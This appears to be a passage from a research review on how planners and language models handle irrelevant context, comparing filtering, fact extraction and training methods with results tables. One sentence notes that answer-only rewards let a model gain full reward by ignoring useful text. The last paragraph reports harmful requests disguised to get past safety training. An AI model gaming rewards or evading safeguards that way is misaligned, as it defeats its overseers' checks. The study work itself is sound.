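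*AMEL* (2026) studies a related problem, how a model's conversation history influences its yes-or-no judgments. Earlier judgments shifted later ones, most of all on ambiguous items. In a check with two models, text without judgments had no significant effect on one, and its effect on the other was about two and a half times smaller than that of earlier judgments. A run of similar judgments can thus influence a model even if they contain no information about the next case. But the experiment doesn't test whether a model would discount those judgments if it knew how they were chosen.

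A direct test of whether a planner understands sampling would be easy to build. Researchers could give the planner the same figure, "open nine times in ten", and vary only the description of its source: every day last month, weekdays only, or no source given. If the task takes place on a Sunday, the planner should rely on the figure if it covers every day, disregard it if it covers only weekdays, and consider asking about the source if none is given.

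## Filtering, training and formal planners as remedies

Removing irrelevant facts from a description requires deciding which facts matter, and removing one that does matter leaves the description incomplete. If a filter drops the lock along with the lamps, the parcel robot is worse off than it was with the full description. The main remedies differ in the information they require and the information they can lose.

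| Remedy | What it needs | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Working backward from the goal | A formal description of every action | Things the plan uses up |
| Learned scores for objects | Solved practice problems and a way to check plans | Shortcuts |
| Extraction into a fixed form | A list of the kinds of facts that matter | Facts with no place in the form |
| Short facts from experience | Earlier attempts at similar tasks | Warnings about events that have not happened yet |
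| Training with distractors | Examples with known answers | Attention to text that matters in other tasks |

### Working backward from the goal

A formal planning problem states what every action requires and changes, so a program can trace which facts a plan might use. Nebel, Dimopoulos and Koehler (1997), in *Ignoring Irrelevant Facts and Operators in Plan Generation*, start from the goal and work backward. For the parcel, the steps are:

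1. To put the parcel down in C, the robot must be in C and holding the parcel.
2. To hold the parcel, it must pick it up in A with an empty hand.
3. To reach C, it must come through an open door from A or B. The door from A is locked and there is no key, so it must come from B.
4. To reach B, it needs an open door from A.

This leaves five facts about the start: the robot is in A, the parcel is in A, the robot's hand is empty, and the doors from A to B and from B to C are open.

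The safest version of this analysis keeps every fact that could play any part in such a chain. It never loses a solution, but it removes very little. For example, putting down a chair would leave the robot with an empty hand, so all the chairs and lamps stay. This version saved no computation in almost all the cases Nebel and colleagues considered. They therefore looked for the smallest set of starting facts from which the goal seems reachable. That set contains no chairs, because the robot's hand is already empty.

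An exact filter would be too slow to help. Nebel and colleagues prove that deciding whether a plan can do without a fact is as hard as planning itself. The obvious test is to delete the fact and check whether a plan still exists, but that requires solving the problem the filter was supposed to make easier. Their standard is also looser than the earlier definition of irrelevance. If the direct door were open, a plan could do without the fact that it is open, because the route through B also works, but deleting that fact would make the plan one move longer.

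Their faster method can delete things that a plan needs, because it ignores that one action can undo the conditions for another. Suppose each door takes a single-use pass and the robot has two passes. The method ignores that the first door uses up a pass, so one pass seems to be enough. The filter deletes the other, and the robot gets stuck in B. Similarly, in a set of problems about rockets, the filter removed one rocket and left the task unsolvable. Keeping every fact that appears in any of the smallest sets fixed this. It would also keep both passes, since each appears in one of those sets. Some other problems required an even more cautious version.

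A program can also learn which objects matter. In *Planning with Learned Object Importance in Large Problem Instances*, Silver, Chitnis and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network on fewer than 50 small problems to give each object a score between 0 and 1. Their program removes objects that score below a threshold, along with every fact about them, plans with what remains, and checks the plan against the full description. If the planning or the check fails, the program lowers the threshold and tries again.

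In one example, a robot has to stack block B on block D. At a threshold of 0.95, only B and D remain, and the attempt fails because block A is on top of B. At about 0.9, A is also included and the plan works. Block C, with a score of 0.03, is still excluded.

In the worst case, the program restores every object, so it finds a plan whenever the underlying planner could have found one from the full list. The program planned much faster than several alternatives on problems with hundreds or thousands of objects. But the check detects only plans that don't work. If the network drops a trolley that would have saved the robot a trip, the longer plan still passes the check, so the program never restores the trolley. The method also needs a full formal description to check plans against, which an agent reading ordinary prose usually lacks.

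### Extracting facts for a solver

When the state is described in ordinary prose, a filter has to rely on a language model's judgment of what matters. EmbodiedRAG, for instance, had a model guess, before it saw the kitchen, which objects a household task would need. *DUPLEX* (Hua, Gu and colleagues, 2026) limits the model to filling in a form with the objects, their relations, the initial state and the goal, using only the kinds of facts that a hand-written PDDL domain file allows. A script turns the form into a PDDL task file, and a solver finds the plan. If the solver fails, a larger model reads its error messages and repairs the file.

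The table shows success rates in percent on 160 problems from planning competitions and on 12 household tasks with 50 runs each.

| Method | Competition problems | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o writes the plan | 11.9 | 27.2 |
| GPT-4o writes the PDDL task file | 71.9 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-8B fills in the form | 83.8 | 50.9 |
| Qwen3-8B fills in the form, GPT-4o repairs failures | 97.5 | 83.5 |

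The third row is the fairest comparison with the first two, because none of these methods includes repairs. Filling in the form worked better than writing PDDL, even though Qwen3-8B is much smaller than GPT-4o. All of these models are now old, and the best models of 2026 are about as good as classical solvers at writing plans for competition problems directly.

The solver's plan is guaranteed to work only in the world the file describes. Hua and colleagues ran the household tasks with a solver setting that also guarantees the shortest plan, and the competition problems with a faster setting that does not.

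The repairs begin only when the solver fails, so they catch only some translation errors. If the file omits the only open door out of room A, the solver finds no route and the larger model can try to repair the file. If the file omits a lock under a "not locked" rule, as in the earlier PDDL example, the solver still returns a plan, so no repair begins.

Hua and colleagues counted a plan as successful only if it was executable and reached the goal. They do not say whether they checked plans against the model's own file or an independent description. Checking against the model's own file would miss the omitted lock.

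The domain file also filters out facts, because a person decided in advance which kinds of facts the planner would need. If it has no entry for wet paint, it cannot express an instruction to stay out of room B until the paint dries. It omits the chairs and lamps for the same reason.

### Short facts and smaller scene graphs

An agent that repeats similar tasks can build its own list of useful facts. In *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (Holt, Pouplin and colleagues, 2026), a model writes short statements after each attempt, such as the position of a hole in a frozen lake. The system then replays the attempt and keeps a statement only if it makes the model's predictions of the next step more accurate. It drops statements that observations in the next attempt contradict and can also merge redundant ones. When planning, the model uses the remaining facts to predict the results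 of possible actions several steps ahead.

The table shows the total reward over 300 steps on the frozen lake and in three household environments.

| Agent | Frozen lake | Household A | Household B | Household C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stored facts | −265.2 | 12.6 | 12.8 | 12.5 |
| Stored facts | 20.2 | 4.7 | 15.5 | 10.6 |
| Stored facts and lookahead | 31.8 | 21.3 | 22.9 | 19.5 |

On the frozen lake, the stored facts helped enormously because they recorded where the agent had fallen in before. They helped mainly by supplying missing information, not by reducing clutter. In the household environments, facts without lookahead gave mixed results, and in the first of these environments the agent did clearly worse than with no stored facts. The averages come from few runs, and the paper gives the number as both three and ten.

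The test for keeping a fact can discard useful facts about events that did not happen during the attempt. Suppose the door between B and C sometimes slams and locks, but stays open during an attempt. A note that the door may slam would not improve any prediction about that attempt, so the system would discard it. Holt and colleagues call their test a rough check because it uses the model's own predictions on the same attempt that produced the fact.

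*GraphThink* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) limits what a household robot remembers. A model picks out the important objects from the instruction, and the robot builds a scene graph of those objects, usually fewer than 20, and their relations. If a new observation contradicts the graph, the robot looks again from another viewpoint. After each part of the task, the model compares its plan with the graph. In one example, the robot has to put lettuce on the table that holds the microwave. The plan names a countertop, but the graph shows the microwave on a side table, so the model changes the plan.

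The full system completed 68.5 percent of test tasks in rooms it had not seen in training. On a separate set of unseen rooms, removing the ability to revise plans lowered success from 68.7 to 59.8 percent. That comparison does not isolate the benefit of a small graph, because the robot without revisions could not correct any mistakes. The system could also remove a puddle from the graph as irrelevant if it isn't mentioned in the instruction.

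A language model that filters the context has to read the same cluttered text as the model it is meant to help, and it can make the same mistakes. Lee and colleagues tested three methods in which a language model improves the prompt, keeps notes or maintains a guide for later tasks. None noticeably reduced the harm from added documents, chats or look-alike text. The methods sometimes left some of the clutter in place or removed information that the task required.

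### Training on cluttered arithmetic

Training changes how the model handles the text without changing the text itself. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, on 30,000 of their graph-based arithmetic problems. The problems had up to 15 reasoning steps and contained no distractors, few ("light"), more ("medium"), many ("hard") or a mixture. The table shows step accuracy, the percentage of new problems for which every equation in the solution was correct.

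| Distractors in training | Up to 15 steps, no distractors | Up to 15 steps, with distractors | 16 to 22 steps, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 | 35.9 | 13.2 |
| Light | 67.3 | 64.8 | 6.9 |
| Medium | 69.4 | 65.8 | 7.2 |
| Hard | 82.3 | 78.0 | 18.6 |
| Mixed | 78.1 | 73.2 | 15.3 |

Training with hard distractors more than doubled accuracy on cluttered problems of familiar length and did not lower it on clean ones. Training with light or medium distractors also improved accuracy on cluttered problems, but lowered it on clean ones by 13 to 15 points. There is no obvious reason why a few distractors would do more harm than many, so chance variation between training runs may explain part of the difference.

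The model may also have learned to recognize distractors built from particular templates rather than to judge relevance in general, because the same program wrote the training and test distractors using the same sentence templates. Even the best model solved fewer than one in five of the longer cluttered problems.

Yang and colleagues then added a guided search. They trained a second model to score partial solutions, using examples they had corrupted with irrelevant quantities or wrong arithmetic. The search generates several possible next steps and continues from those with the best scores.

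On the longer problems, search most improved the model trained with medium distractors, raising its accuracy by 6.29 percentage points, from 7.23 to 13.52 percent. That is still below the 18.57 percent that the model trained with hard distractors reached without search. With search, that model reached 24.17 percent. On problems of familiar length, search added between 0.5 and 4.3 points. Search also generates more text per problem, so a fairer comparison would give the unguided model the same number of attempts.

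### Rewarding the model for finding useful text

Lee and colleagues built NoisyInstruct, a training set covering mathematics, programming, science and conversation. Some questions appear alone, and others come with a useful hint, a distractor or both. The team used the set in three ways. In supervised training, the model learned to reproduce example answers along with the useful reference material. In the first type of reinforcement learning, it received a reward for a correct final answer. In the second, it received an additional reward for copying or paraphrasing the useful information into a marked part of its reasoning. Another model compared that part with the known hint.

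The extra reward addresses a gap in rewards based only on answers. With those rewards, a model can earn the full reward by ignoring the useful text and recalling the answer from earlier training, or by reasoning from a distractor and reaching the right answer by luck.

The table shows Qwen3-4B's results on NoisyBench. Each figure is a harmonic mean over eleven sets of problems, which gives low scores extra weight.

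| Method | Random documents | Random chats | Look-alike text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 35.7 | 34.8 | 24.6 |
| Different prompt | 34.8 | 32.6 | 25.0 |
| Supervised training | 21.2 | 21.7 | 16.7 |
| Reward for correct answers | 38.1 | 39.2 | 31.5 |
| Reward for correct answers and useful text | 44.6 | 40.8 | 33.4 |

Lee and colleagues give the last result for random documents as 55.5, but the harmonic mean of the eleven scores in that row is 44.6. The reported figure can't be right, because a harmonic mean can't exceed the ordinary average, which is 51.0 here. Training with both rewards therefore raised the untrained model's result by about 9 points, not 20.

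Most of the remaining advantage over rewarding only correct answers comes from one set of logic problems, on which the score rose from 15.9 to 33.4. If that score had stayed at 15.9, the advantage with random documents would have been about one point instead of 6.5. With chats or look-alike text, the extra reward added only about two points.

The baseline is also uncertain. In the benchmark's main results, the untrained model scored 45.2 with random documents, slightly more than the trained model's 44.6. The paper lists the same version of Qwen3-4B for both experiments. Different test settings could explain the gap, but until it is resolved, the size of the benefit remains in doubt. Qwen3-30B, the largest model trained, gained only one to three points from the two rewards.

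Supervised training lowered the results of both Qwen3 models on problems with every kind of added text, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the models forgetting skills they already had. Training with the two rewards also improved performance on problems without added text, but some of that improvement may come from the clean examples in NoisyInstruct.

### Practising with unreliable tools and users

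*Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train agents that serve simulated customers. During training, some customers were vague, changed their minds or added unnecessary details. Some tools failed or returned incomplete, misleading or redundant output.

The agent made 64 attempts at each task, and noise affected at most half of them. Training began without noise. When the agent's success rate with noise came within five percentage points of its rate without noise, the program made the noise more frequent and more difficult. It compared noisy attempts only with other noisy attempts, so it did not penalize the agent for facing a harder version of the task.

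The table shows average success rates in percent for two of the six types of task in their tests.

| Model and training | Retail, noisy | Retail, clean | Delivery, noisy | Delivery, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no extra training | 24.1 | 35.3 | 11.8 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained without noise | 31.8 | 46.5 | 16.0 | 21.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained with noise | 36.4 | 47.6 | 21.5 | 22.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, no extra training | 31.1 | 49.1 | 19.5 | 23.0 |
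| Qwen3-32B, trained without noise | 37.7 | 58.6 | 23.8 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained with noise | 43.2 | 60.3 | 28.8 | 29.0 |

Training without noise also helps, so it is the fair baseline for training with noise. Chen and colleagues found that adding noise to training raised success by 1.3 to 7 points on noisy tasks and by 0.5 to 3 points on clean ones, across all six types of task and both models. The smallest gains could be due to chance.

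Mixing clean and noisy attempts during training was essential. When every training attempt was noisy, the smaller model completed 13.3 percent of noisy deliveries and 14.8 percent of clean ones, which was worse than the 16.0 and 21.3 percent it completed after training without noise.

These tests used AgentNoiseBench, whose noise falls into nearly the same categories as the training noise, so they don't show how the agents would cope with an unfamiliar fault. They also don't show whether the agents got better at ignoring redundant output, because each score covers redundant output, failures and false statements together. On noisy retail tasks, the trained 8B agent made 11.4 tool calls per conversation, down from 13.9 before training. It may have been misled less often, given up sooner on failing tools, or both.

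### Ignoring clutter without missing warnings

How much a filter should remove depends on the cost of its two possible errors. Suppose keeping an irrelevant sentence costs h on average, dropping a relevant one costs H, and a sentence has probability r of being relevant. The filter should keep the sentence if

```
r × H > (1 − r) × h,   which means   r > h / (h + H)
```

If a surplus sentence adds 0.01 moves for the parcel robot and missing the lock adds one move, the filter should keep any sentence with more than about a 1 percent chance of being relevant. If trying the locked door also sets off an alarm that adds five moves, the threshold falls to about 0.2 percent. A filter that keeps only sentences that are probably relevant would therefore drop many warnings worth keeping.

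None of these filtering and training experiments separately reports how often models use irrelevant information and how often they leave out information they need. In the arithmetic problems, a solution fails on path accuracy if it includes a distractor or omits a needed quantity, so the score can't show whether training made one error rarer and the other more common. The reward for finding useful text depends on a hint that helps answer the question, so a warning about something outside the question would receive no reward. Agents that practise with misleading tool output might learn to ignore a note about free baggage because it is false in training, even though the same note is true in some real booking system.

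A suitable test would need pairs of tasks with similar sentences. One version of the parcel task could mention that the floor in B is wet, and the other that the paint in B is wet and nobody may enter. A planner that ignored the sentence in both versions, or avoided B in both, would get one version wrong.

Two earlier results suggest that filtering can also lose useful information. Masking the attention heads that respond to distractors made the right answer less likely in three of five models when the text also contained a helpful sentence. Summaries of programming sessions omitted rules about how to work far more often than they omitted descriptions of what to build.

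In the closest thing to a test of both errors, Lee and colleagues disguised harmful requests to get past a model's safety training and placed them after unrelated text. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 49 percent of the requests when random documents came first, compared with 38 percent without the documents, while the rate for gpt-oss-120b fell from 82 to 76 percent. The models refused harmless questions about as often as before, or less often. Irrelevant text thus did not consistently make these models miss harmful requests. But none of them had gone through the training with noise, so we can't tell from this test whether a model that learns to ignore irrelevant text also becomes more likely to overlook a harmful request.
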